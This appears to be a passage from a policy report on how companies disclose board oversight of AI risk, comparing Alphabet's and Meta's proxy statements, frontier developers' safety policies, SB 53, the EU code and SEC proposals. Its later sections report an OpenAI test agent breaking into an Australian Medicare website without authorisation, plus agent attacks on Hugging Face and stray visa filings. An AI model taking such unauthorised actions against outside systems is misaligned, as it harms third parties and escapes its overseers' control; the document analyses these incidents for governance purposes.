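In the S&P study, mentioning a report to the board on top risks was the most reliable sign of a strong company, because many other companies did not mention one. All 97 companies now disclose that their board or a committee receives reports on cybersecurity. Perhaps every company that large does this, and perhaps the rule pushed a few to start. Either way, readers can no longer use the statement to tell the companies apart. A mandatory question separates good boards from poor ones only if some companies have to give a worse answer. Here, a company can truthfully say "management reports to the committee" whether management gives a thorough review every quarter or speaks for ten minutes once a year.

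## What AI developers already disclose about board oversight

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft develop advanced AI models and have shares listed in the United States, so Item 407(h) requires each of them to describe how its board oversees risk. OpenAI and Anthropic are private. The safety policies that they write and revise themselves describe their boards' role, and a few new laws require them to publish parts of those policies.

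### Alphabet

The risk oversight passage in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) is less than a page long and does not mention AI. It states that the board is responsible for overseeing risk management and that management reports critical risks to the directors, including through an annual company-wide risk assessment. A chart assigns strategy, product innovation, major lawsuits and data privacy, among other risks, to the full board. The Audit Committee oversees financial matters and the reliability of Alphabet's infrastructure, and a Risk and Compliance Committee oversees legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. AI could fall under almost any of these headings.

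The board set up the Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. In a letter in the proxy statement, the board's chair, John Hennessy, connects the change to the issues that emerging technology and generative AI raise. The committee met once before the end of the year, while the Audit Committee met 13 times in 2025. Both committees have the same three members and the same chair, so the new committee gives legal and operational risks their own agenda but brings no additional directors to them. Readers can learn more about the change from the membership table, which shows this overlap, than from the statement that it "further strengthened" the company's risk management framework.

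Most of what Alphabet discloses about its board and AI comes about 60 pages later, in its response to a shareholder proposal. The Shareholder Association for Research & Education, acting for the pension plan of the United Church of Canada, had proposed that the Audit Committee's charter give the committee formal oversight of AI. The association complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from the duties in its committee charters in October 2025, and that the Audit Committee's charter left it unclear whether the board formally oversaw serious AI risks.

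The board opposed the proposal. It said that the full board oversees AI, including the human rights risks, and that its meetings cover AI strategy "regularly and extensively". It added that the Risk and Compliance Committee helps oversee the company's main risks, including those related to AI, "as needed". It defended the charters' broad wording, saying it lets the committees adapt as risks change.

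The directors have a point, because AI affects nearly everything Alphabet does, and putting AI in one committee's charter might make the other directors feel that someone else was handling it. But in Ittner and Keusch's survey, boards were most involved when the whole board and its committees both had defined duties. "As needed" does not define a duty, since it would be true whether the committee discussed AI at every meeting or never. The reply also covers AI strategy and AI risk together, so a board that spent far more time on the cost of data centers than on safety could have written it.

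In response to another proposal, on AI-generated misinformation, Alphabet said that it manages AI risks under the oversight of internal committees that include senior managers and directors. It did not name the directors. Sundar Pichai is both chief executive and a director, so the statement would be accurate even if he were the only director on those committees.

The proposal on AI oversight at Alphabet won about 4% of the vote in June 2026. That understates its support among ordinary shareholders, because the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold almost 53% of the voting power and sit on the board that opposed it. If both voted against it, perhaps a tenth of the other votes were in favor, which is still very few.

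Even so, the proposal required the board to explain itself publicly on a subject its Item 407(h) disclosure had left out. The proponents relied on the federal rule on shareholder proposals, which the SEC has proposed to abolish. Without that rule, Alphabet's 2026 proxy statement could have omitted every passage linking particular committees to AI risk and still met Item 407(h).

### Meta

The risk oversight passage in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists generative AI under "product compliance", together with cybersecurity, the well-being of young users and the integrity of Meta's platforms, and assigns all of them to the audit and privacy committee. Shareholders therefore know which directors to question about generative AI, which they could not learn from Alphabet's passage.

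Meta lists generative AI under the heading of compliance, which means following laws and regulations, but a model could be dangerous without breaking any. The board committee that oversees it also oversees the accounts, the auditors, tax, major legal cases and a privacy program that Meta runs under an order from the Federal Trade Commission. The committee met five times between its creation in June 2025 and the end of the year, and readers cannot tell how much of those meetings was spent on AI. Two of its three members left the board at the May 2026 annual meeting, so most of the directors now responsible for generative AI are new to the committee.

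Meta also has a risk and strategy committee, which met twice in 2025. The chart of risk duties lists no category of risk for this committee, only strategic priorities, opportunities and initiatives. Elsewhere, Meta says the committee advises the board on balancing growth against the company's exposure to risk.

The lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, puts AI first in his account of the board's year. He writes that the directors oversaw spending on talent and technology, the development of frontier models and the expansion of infrastructure, all of which are investments. He discusses harm only when describing the board's work on young users and abuse on the platforms.

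The test that would have exposed part of Boeing's gap also works for Alphabet and Meta. The worst possible results of developing a frontier model include a user getting help with a biological weapon, thieves copying the model, and an AI agent attacking other companies' computers. Neither company's risk oversight passage mentions help with biological weapons or attacks by AI agents. Model theft would presumably come under cybersecurity, which Alphabet assigns to the full board and Meta to the audit and privacy committee. As with Boeing, the omissions do not prove that nobody on the board oversees these risks.

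### Scoring the two passages

The table shows how the two companies' risk oversight passages compare with the eleven practices that Beasley and colleagues looked for. Only one reader judged the passages, whereas Beasley and colleagues also used a second scorer.

| Practice | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Board is responsible for risk oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Board delegates oversight to a committee | Yes | Yes |
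| A named manager leads risk management | No | No |
| Management has its own risk committee | No | No |
| Particular managers own particular risks | No | No |
| Board receives a report on top risks | Yes | Yes |
| That report comes at least once a year | Yes, judging by the annual risk assessment | No interval, only "regular" reports |
| Risk management covers strategic risks | Yes | Yes |
| Risk management feeds into strategy | No | No, though a committee's duties elsewhere suggest it |
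| Company considers its risk culture | No | No |
| Board helps set the appetite for risk | No | No |
| Total | 5 | 4 |

Both totals are close to the averages for strong and satisfactory companies in the S&P study, so both passages look ordinary for large, well-managed companies. Those averages may no longer be a fair standard, because companies have had another decade to copy each other's formats.

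The totals also don't measure what the companies disclose about AI. Meta would still score 4 if it deleted the words "generative AI" from its passage. The practices that Beasley and colleagues found most useful concern how information reaches the board, and neither company applies any of them to AI in particular. A shareholder can't learn who reports to the directors on the safety of new models, whether they report before or after a release, or whether they could report a problem that the chief executive wanted to keep quiet.

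### Microsoft

Alphabet's critics named Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast as companies that had already assigned AI oversight to a board committee. But some of Microsoft's statements about its board are so general that any large company could make them. In 2025 it wrote that it looks for directors who can contribute to overseeing a "broad range of business, risk, and regulatory matters".

According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), shareholders used a proposal in Microsoft's October 2026 proxy statement to request a report on how well the company's human rights checks work, and in particular whether customers such as armed forces misuse its AI and cloud services. The proposal won more than 26% of the vote in 2025, and its filers resubmitted it for the December 8, 2026 meeting.

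The higher figure at Microsoft doesn't prove that its shareholders care more, because the two votes were on different subjects and Microsoft has no founders who hold a majority of the votes. But the Microsoft proposal asks for evidence that a process works, which a committee chart can't supply. It concerns management's checks, though, so even a full answer might leave out what the directors did with the results.

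### Three studies of what companies write about AI risk

Researchers have begun large-scale studies of the AI risks that companies disclose and the harms that follow, but none of these studies measures how companies describe their boards.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. By then, 26% of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business, and only 7% did the reverse. Some companies with little AI of their own may face real risks from it, for example from competitors or fraudsters. Others may have mentioned AI because their peers did.

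The search was reliable, since only 2 of 385 matches that the researchers checked by hand had nothing to do with AI. But a match shows only that a company mentioned AI, not that it described a risk well. To judge content, the researchers read 495 sentences from 50 companies, including the ten largest US technology companies. About a tenth of the sentences did not describe a risk. Many of the rest were generic or gave no details of what the company was doing about the risk.

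Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, put a number on the generic part, using 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the United Kingdom. UK law requires these companies to describe their principal risks, and the official guidance, which is not binding, asks for risks specific to the company. A language model found the passages about AI risk and graded each one:

- A boilerplate passage might state only that AI is developing fast and may affect the business.
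- A moderate passage identifies an area, such as regulation, but does not explain how the harm would come about or what the company is doing to prevent it.
- A substantive passage describes a specific mechanism and concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets.

Between 2020 and 2025, the share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% to 41.2%. Only 4.3% of reports earned the substantive grade in 2025, about a tenth of those that mentioned the risk, so the substantive share grew by at most 4.3 percentage points while the share mentioning the risk grew by 38.

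The grading behind the 4.3% is somewhat strict. Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the most common grade among its passages, so a report with two substantive passages and three generic ones counts as generic. They also compared the language model's answers with only one person's labels, and that person settled disagreements after seeing the model's answers, which may make the model look more accurate than it is. Correcting either problem is unlikely to raise a share of a tenth to a majority.

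Their example of a substantive passage describes a £5 million budget for bringing three AI systems into line with EU law by a certain date. The passage is useful and easy to check, but it doesn't mention directors. A company could earn the top grade throughout its report without showing that its board had discussed AI.

Only seven reports in the collection disclosed a harm that the company's AI had already caused. Perhaps few of these companies had caused any, since most use AI but don't build it. Checking that requires an independent record of harms.

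In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents in which AI systems had caused harm, from three public databases, and 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the systems. They used language models to sort the incidents and the risk factors in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, security weaknesses or false information. For the 1,901 incidents where the company had filed reports both before and after the harm, they checked whether it had disclosed that type of risk at either time.

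| Disclosed before the incident? | Disclosed afterward? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 845 | 44.5% |
| No | Yes | 99 | 5.2% |
| Yes | No | 7 | 0.4% |
| No | No | 950 | 50.0% |

In one of the incidents, in November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had already disclosed that type of risk. In the same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet disclosed no risk of that type in its filings before or after.

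The two examples fit a wider pattern. Companies disclosed the type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but for only 2% of those that damaged public information, democracy or the distribution of power. The gap was almost as large among the 13 companies that had incidents of both kinds, so it isn't merely the result of different companies causing different harms. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute it to materiality, since a crash or data leak may cost shareholders money, while a harm spread across society seldom gives anyone grounds to sue. They studied disclosures but not costs, so they can't rule out that some of the omitted risks were also material.

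Disclosure has broadened quickly. The share of incidents involving a type of risk the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But this measure is lenient, because any sentence about the right type of risk counts as a match. When the researchers checked a sample of matches, almost half of those that held up relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

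Judging by their disclosures, companies also learned little from their own incidents. After the 845 incidents of a type they had already disclosed, they left the relevant passage unchanged 45% of the time and made only general edits another 44%. The companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 total incidents. This is the most discouraging result for someone trying to judge a board, because a report of a specific failure would give shareholders an event to ask the directors about.

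The study also shows that a company's list of risks reveals little about who oversees them. Alphabet had disclosed the type of risk in advance for 44% of its incidents, and it discusses AI at length in its risk factors, but it does not mention AI in its passage on risk oversight.

In 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents in the databases, no company registered with the SEC had provided or used the system, so most of the recorded harm lies outside these filings. The databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, and Anthropic also ranks high among the private developers. These counts depend on media coverage, which favors famous companies, but they show that a review of AI developers needs to cover more than proxy statements.

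### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, and the rules include a role for the board. In some respects, these rules are more specific than anything in Alphabet's or Meta's proxy statement.

In September 2024, OpenAI announced that a Safety and Security Committee of its board would oversee model launches and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Management would brief the committee on the safety tests of major new models, and the full board would also receive periodic briefings. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of employees reviews the tests and advises the chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, who decides whether to release the model. The committee can see how the process works, review the decision and demand reports,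 and the board can reverse the decision.

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether safeguards were adequate. Before going ahead with a model, they had to share their decision, the report behind it and any feedback from inside and outside the company with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of its directors. The board also had to approve changes to the policy.

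Both policies tie the information to an event, so an outsider could ask after any major release whether the board received the test results. Alphabet's "as needed" wording doesn't specify when directors must hear about AI. Anthropic's policy goes further than OpenAI's by specifying which papers directors must receive beforehand. But at both companies, executives make the decision and prepare what the board sees, so the rules don't guarantee directors a source of information independent of management.

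The policies are also promises about procedure, and outsiders can rarely check whether the companies keep them. Neither policy commits the company to publish how often the board questioned or reversed a release. Each company can also rewrite its policy. Anthropic has replaced its October 2024 version, so those terms show how much a developer is willing to publish but are not necessarily its current rules. Shareholders in a listed company at least receive a new description of board oversight every year, on a fixed date and under the SEC's rule against misleading proxy statements.

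### What AI laws make public

California was the first US state to require such policies by law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, places the heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, follow and publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must also cover the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out the rest of it.

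The law does not mention the board in that requirement, so a developer could describe a committee of managers and leave out the directors. It may redact the published text to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, though it has to describe what kind of material it removed and why. The law bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether the company is following its framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. As with Item 407(h), that rule deters false statements more than vague ones.

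SB 53 sets specific requirements involving directors only in its whistleblower provisions. A large developer must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share their reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This requirement doesn't cover an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. Regular reporting to directors addresses one of the main failings the plaintiffs alleged at Boeing. But the developer doesn't have to publish how many reports the directors received or what they did about them, so the provision may improve oversight without outsiders learning anything about a particular board.

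New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's approach. It also requires developers to publish a safety framework, and it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state.

The European Union comes closer to asking developers about their boards. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, managing them and checking that the safeguards work. The oversight role can go to the board in its supervisory capacity or to another suitable independent body. Developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they divided these responsibilities. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the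 code in 2025, while Meta refused.

Signatories give the full framework to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models. They have to publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. The table separates what the public can read from what stays with regulators or inside the company.

| Source of the duty | Information | Who receives it |
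|---|---|---|
| Item 407(h) | The board's role in overseeing risk in general | The public |
| SB 53 | Framework, including internal governance practices | The public, with redactions |
| SB 53 | Summary of risk assessments for a new model | The public, with redactions |
| SB 53 | Summary of catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models | California's Office of Emergency Services |
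| SB 53 | Employees' reports of dangers and the company's responses | The developer's officers and directors |
| EU code | Full framework, including who oversees severe risks | The EU's AI Office |
| EU code | Summary of the framework, where necessary | The public |

Regulators receive some of the information that would help most in judging a developer, as the Federal Reserve did with Silicon Valley Bank. There are good reasons to keep part of this information private, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. Those reasons are weaker for facts about the board, such as which directors oversee safety and how often they see test results.

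The U.S. government has so far relied on a voluntary accord that nobody can enforce in court. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it at the White House on September 29, 2026, and it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Five months earlier, the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, had told shareholders that it did not need to write AI into a committee's charter. Depending on the accord's terms for the committee, Alphabet may have to change that charter, or it may argue that a committee that deals with AI "as needed" is enough.

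## Whether a similar rule could inform anyone about frontier AI risk

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee has proposed that the agency require companies to describe how their boards oversee AI. The committee adopted the proposal on December 4, 2025, by 14 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025).

### The committee's proposal and the SEC's response

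The committee wanted the SEC to issue guidance under existing parts of Regulation S-K, including Item 106, instead of writing a separate set of AI rules. As Ervine (2025), in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee*, a blog post for corporate lawyers, reports, companies would have to:

- define what they mean by "artificial intelligence";
- disclose the board's mechanisms, "if any", for overseeing the deployment of AI at the company;
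- report separately on how they deploy AI and, if material, how it affects their internal operations and their dealings with consumers.

The law blog freewritings.law found the recommendations similar in spirit to the cybersecurity rules. The recommendations were not written with frontier developers in mind. They would apply to a supermarket that uses AI to order stock, but the term "deployment" might not cover a model that a developer is still training or testing.

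SEC chair Paul Atkins rejected the idea at the same meeting, arguing that existing rules already let investors learn how AI affects a company and that the SEC should not add requirements for every "new thing" (Atkins, 2025, *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*). He repeated his opposition to disclosure "checklists" in a 2026 speech on AI, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*. Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda also had doubts, but Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw called the recommendation "very helpful" in her *Remarks at the Meeting of the Investor Advisory Committee* (2025), published by Mondo Visione.

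In the White House accord of September 2026, each of six frontier developers promised to designate "an independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the teams that run its safety controls, receive reports from internal and external auditors, and make sure that the problems they find are fixed. The commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) do not require a company to publish who sits on the committee, what it receives or how often it meets. The accord also says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

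### The case for a rule

The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025), a post on a blog about directors' liability, supports the committee's proposal. It argues that companies should tell investors what their boards do to oversee AI, and that investors would want to know if a board is doing nothing. It also criticizes the committee for leaving out the risks of AI and how other companies' use of AI could affect a business. As an example, it cites a lawsuit in which Reddit's shareholders allege that the company played down the damage from Google's use of AI.

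Another argument for disclosure is that a catastrophe caused by a frontier AI model, like a crash caused by flight-control software, would probably not appear in a developer's accounts until after it happened. Many of the people at risk own no shares, so they can't demand answers at an annual meeting. Since the six developers have already promised to set up board committees, describing those committees would take them little extra work.

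A rule might also change conduct. For example, a developer that had to publish the list of events its staff must report to the board might discover that it had no such list and then write one.

### Objections and replies

An SEC rule would focus on what matters to investors. If a developer's agent breaks into a foreign government's website, the developer's shareholders may lose almost nothing, however alarmed the government is. Peirce (2025), in *Iceboxes And Soapboxes*, pointed out that the committee had limited only its third item to material information, and argued that the SEC has no authority to require disclosure of immaterial information unless Congress tells it to.

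The SEC's rules may come to require less disclosure. *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (Atkins, 2026) describes letters asking the SEC for a general "materiality overlay", which would let companies omit immaterial information even when a specific rule calls for it. A company might then be able to leave out how its board oversees cybersecurity risk, which it must now describe even if that risk is not material.

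Supporters of a rule can reply that some harms to others become costly to the company through lawsuits, lost customers or new laws. But Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies rarely disclose risks of harm spread across society. A better answer is to put the duty in a safety law, whose purpose is to protect the public, as California did with SB 53.

Many developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are private, so the SEC's rules on boards do not reach them. A law could, because it can apply to any company that trains a sufficiently advanced model. Waiting for private developers to list their shares is a poor alternative. A&O Shearman notes that the SEC has proposed at least five years of lighter requirements for every newly listed company, although the relief the firm lists does not include the descriptions of board oversight.

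Uyeda (2025), in *Remarks by Commissioner Uyeda for Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, doubted that disclosures about boards would give investors much insight, especially where responsibilities are "diffuse or still evolving". The record of Items 407(h) and 106 supports him on narrative descriptions, but his argument is weaker against asking for dates and numbers. If nobody on a frontier developer's board has clear responsibility for catastrophic risk, that is also one of the most useful things an outsider could learn.

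Peirce also asked why disclosure rules should force conformity when a company with a handful of employees uses AI so differently from a global one. Her question is a good one for a rule that covers thousands of companies, but it applies less to a few developers that build similar models, test them for similar dangers and have signed the same accord.

A more detailed disclosure might also give false comfort, as it did in Demek's experiment when investors compared it with a vaguer one. Readers of disclosures about frontier AI would include researchers and government specialists who know the subject, but they still couldn't observe what the board does. Evidence of what happened, such as the date directors learned of an incident, would protect them better than fuller descriptions of procedure.

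Security concerns limit what anyone can publish about how an agent got into a server. But an attacker can't use the date a committee heard about the break-in, so a developer can publish that date later without the technical details.

The last objection is that an agency can use a disclosure rule to regulate companies without admitting it. Peirce warned that the committee's second item "could nudge companies to set up a superfluous AI oversight function", and Uyeda cautioned against a "backdoor attempt to regulate AI". The objection is fair for the SEC, which is supposed to inform investors, not decide how boards should work. A legislature that wants developers to have a safety committee can require one openly and defend that decision.

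Uyeda's remedy for bad governance is for investors to keep their money out of the company, which would raise its cost of capital. That does little for anyone who never invested, such as a hospital or government agency whose computers are attacked by an AI developer's agent.

### How frontier AI differs from ordinary disclosure

Statistical tests of ordinary disclosures rely on comparing many companies. Beasley and colleagues had 243 companies and still struggled to separate the effect of the text from the effect of size. With six developers, nobody could estimate how much more often good boards make a particular statement than poor ones do.

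Because there are few frontier AI companies, specialists can follow each one closely and read every disclosure in full. The companies can also copy each other's disclosures more easily. The signatories of the accord plan to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. These meetings may improve their controls, but their descriptions of those controls could become nearly identical within a year or two. Large companies' disclosures under Item 407(h) took much longer to become that similar.

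Catastrophes are so rare that readers can learn little from a clean record, but smaller incidents are more common. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about security incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended. Each incident is a chance to observe how quickly information about a problem spreads inside the company. Good handling of small incidents is some evidence, though not proof, that a board would handle a catastrophe well, and it may be the best evidence available before one happens.

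Developers also change their models and testing methods within months, so an annual description published in January may be out of date by autumn. They would do better to report certain events soon after they happen and use the annual document for totals.

### Which facts would be worth requiring

A rule could require disclosure of at least six kinds of facts. The value of each depends on whether a weak board could truthfully publish the same thing, whether anyone could check it, and what drawbacks publication would have.

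Any board can name a committee, and the accord already commits six companies to having one, so the name only tells outsiders which directors to question. The list of members is more useful because it can show that a new committee has the same members as an old one, as at Alphabet. Both facts are easy to check and take almost no effort to publish.

The frequency of board briefings limits how long a routine report can wait before directors hear it. An auditor could confirm the number from the minutes, and publishing it would be cheap. However, a weak board could match any figure by holding short meetings.

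Almost every board has the legal power to overrule its chief executive, so a statement that directors "can" stop a model's release adds little. A company would tell outsiders more by disclosing what happens if the directors do nothing. The release might go ahead unless the board objects, or it might need the directors' recorded approval. If approval is required, a passive board could still approve everything, but an auditor or a court could find the record. Requiring approval may slow releases, but the delay would come from the requirement itself, not from disclosing it. The disclosure should also cover training and internal tests, because a model can cause harm before its release.

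A rule could require companies to disclose which events must reach the board and by what deadline. At first this is only a promise, and a weak board could make the same one, but keeping it is harder. The rule would need to fix the categories of event, such as an agent entering an outside computer system without permission, and count the deadline from when any employee first records the event. If executives could wait until they had judged an incident to be serious, they would control the deadline. The main drawback is that directors might receive too many minor reports, though staff could group similar ones together.

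Suppose that companies with good boards get such reports to directors on time in 95% of incidents, and companies with poorer boards do so in 60%. A late report is then one-eighth as likely at a company with a good board as at one with a poorer board (5% against 40%). A reader who had thought good and poor boards equally likely should lower the probability of a good one from 50% to 11%. A punctual report is about 1.6 times as likely at a company with a good board (95% against 60%), so it raises the probability from 50% to only 61%. Five punctual reports in a row would raise it to about 91% if the incidents were independent, but the same staff would probably handle all five, so the true figure would be lower.

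The number of decisions on which a board overruled management would be hard to interpret. Zero could mean a passive board or careful executives who bring it sensible plans, while a high number could mean a vigilant board or reckless managers. Outsiders could check the figure only through the minutes. Publishing it could also do damage, because directors who feared headlines or lawsuits might settle disagreements in private calls and keep them out of the minutes. Readers would learn more from a short account of one or two important decisions, published a year later, than from a count.

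A weak board can hire a lenient auditor and give it a narrow task, so to judge outside verification, readers would need to know the auditor's name, what it examined, who chose it and whether it could speak to directors without executives in the room. Verification demands more of the developer than the other items do, since the developer has to pay for it and let outsiders see secret material, but it makes those items more believable. If a company missed its deadline in 20% of a large number of incidents, an auditor who checked ten at random would have an 89% chance of finding at least one miss (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

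### The Medicare breach

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI was running the agent in an internal test, without its public models' usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

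The agent found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says the incident could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

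| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the Medicare statistics website | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old tests and training runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the website offline | 88 |
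| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| September 24 | The prime minister announces it | 97 |

OpenAI attributed the four weeks between its discovery and its email to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary hearing on October 6 and said the company had learned that it should inform people even when it has only partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately.

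Information Age's timeline follows the news through the Australian government almost hour by hour, but it does not mention OpenAI's directors. Readers therefore can't tell from it whether executives told the directors in mid-August and the directors agreed to wait, or whether the directors heard only after the email went out. Someone trying to improve the company's oversight would need to know which happened, because outsiders could question the directors' judgment in the first case, while in the second the weakness was in the system that was supposed to inform them.

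The six kinds of facts would have helped with this question to very different degrees.

| Fact disclosed | What outsiders could have learned | Help in judging the escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Named committee | Which directors to ask | Little |
| Frequency of briefings | How long a routine report might wait | Some |
| Who can stop a release | Nothing relevant, because the agent was in an internal test | None |
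| Events and deadlines | When directors should have heard and, if published, when they did | Most |
| Decisions overruled | Whether directors forced an earlier notification | Little, unless they did |
| Outside verification | Whether the published dates were right | Considerable, but only if there were dates to verify |

OpenAI had announced a Safety and Security Committee in 2024, so the first fact was already public. But OpenAI had tied that committee's briefings to the safety tests of major new models, and this agent was in an internal test. Disclosing that briefings were quarterly would have helped a little more. If August 12 fell at a random point between two briefings, the chance of a briefing before September 10 was 29 in 91, or about 32%. With monthly briefings, it would have been about 95%.

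If OpenAI had publicly promised to tell the committee within 72 hours whenever an agent entered an outside system without permission, the directors should have known by August 15. If it also had to publish the date it told them, readers could have seen whether it kept the promise and whether the directors had three weeks or more to press for an earlier warning to Australia.

The kinds of incident the rule covered would have mattered as much as its deadline. If it covered only "serious" incidents, OpenAI's staff could have judged the breach low in impact, as Services Australia itself first did, and not told the board. They would have had more trouble arguing that a rule on unauthorized access did not apply to entering a government server without a password.

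The deadline would not have helped with the first 54 days, before OpenAI found the breach. That delay was a failure of monitoring. OpenAI found the breach only because it was searching old records after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To judge the delay, outsiders would need the date of the breach as well as the date OpenAI found it.

A late report to directors would also not prove that the board's oversight was poor. The data were not sensitive, and the Australian government took nine days to pass the news from an agency's inbox to the prime minister's office. But OpenAI already knew about the Hugging Face attack, so by August a careful board would have had reason to ask to be told promptly of any similar case.

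The existing cybersecurity rule would probably not have required OpenAI to disclose these facts even if it had been a listed company. The rule covers threats to a company's own systems and data, and the danger here was to someone else's.

### Public disclosure, confidential reports and audits

The Medicare case shows why some information should reach a regulator or a victim before the public. If OpenAI had published the details on September 10, anyone could have tried the same trick on the server during the five days before the agency took it offline. Australian officials worried about this kind of publicity, and the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent.

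Governments are considering compulsory incident reports. Jay Clayton, who heads the US government's Super Intelligence Force, said in October that reporting was a central priority for the group, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. The group has 120 days from October 4 to make recommendations. Australia is considering a similar duty, and OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry that it would welcome one.

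These plans cover incidents, not boards, but a regulator could add one line to the form asking when the directors learned of the event. The regulator could also request the papers the directors received and question the directors afterward, which readers of a published document cannot do.

Confidential reporting works only if the regulator uses what it receives, and the Federal Reserve acted too slowly on what it knew about Silicon Valley Bank. OpenAI's email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours, partly because the company had sent it to an address meant for tips from the public. Outsiders know this only because a senator asked for the documents and a minister released them in November. If reports stay secret permanently, outsiders must trust the regulator as well as the board.

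An auditor can check private records without publishing them. Under the accord, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether a developer's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. But Business Standard notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method, so a favorable opinion at one company may mean less than at another. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and if the committee ignored a warning, the published commitments would not require the auditor to tell anyone else.

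Checking when incidents were reported to the board would be much simpler than judging whether a model is safe. An auditor could compare the developer's incident log with the committee's records and confirm how many reports arrived late, without needing an agreed method for testing AI. The developer could then publish the number of incidents in each category, the typical and longest delays in telling the board, and the auditor's opinion on those figures. The regulator could receive the details.

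A company could still leave incidents out of the log, so the auditor would have to search other records for missing incidents. Whistleblowers and victims might reveal others. Punctual reports also would not show whether directors understood them or asked good questions. To find that out, someone independent would have to read the minutes and interview the directors. A regulator could do this far more easily at six developers than at thousands of listed companies.
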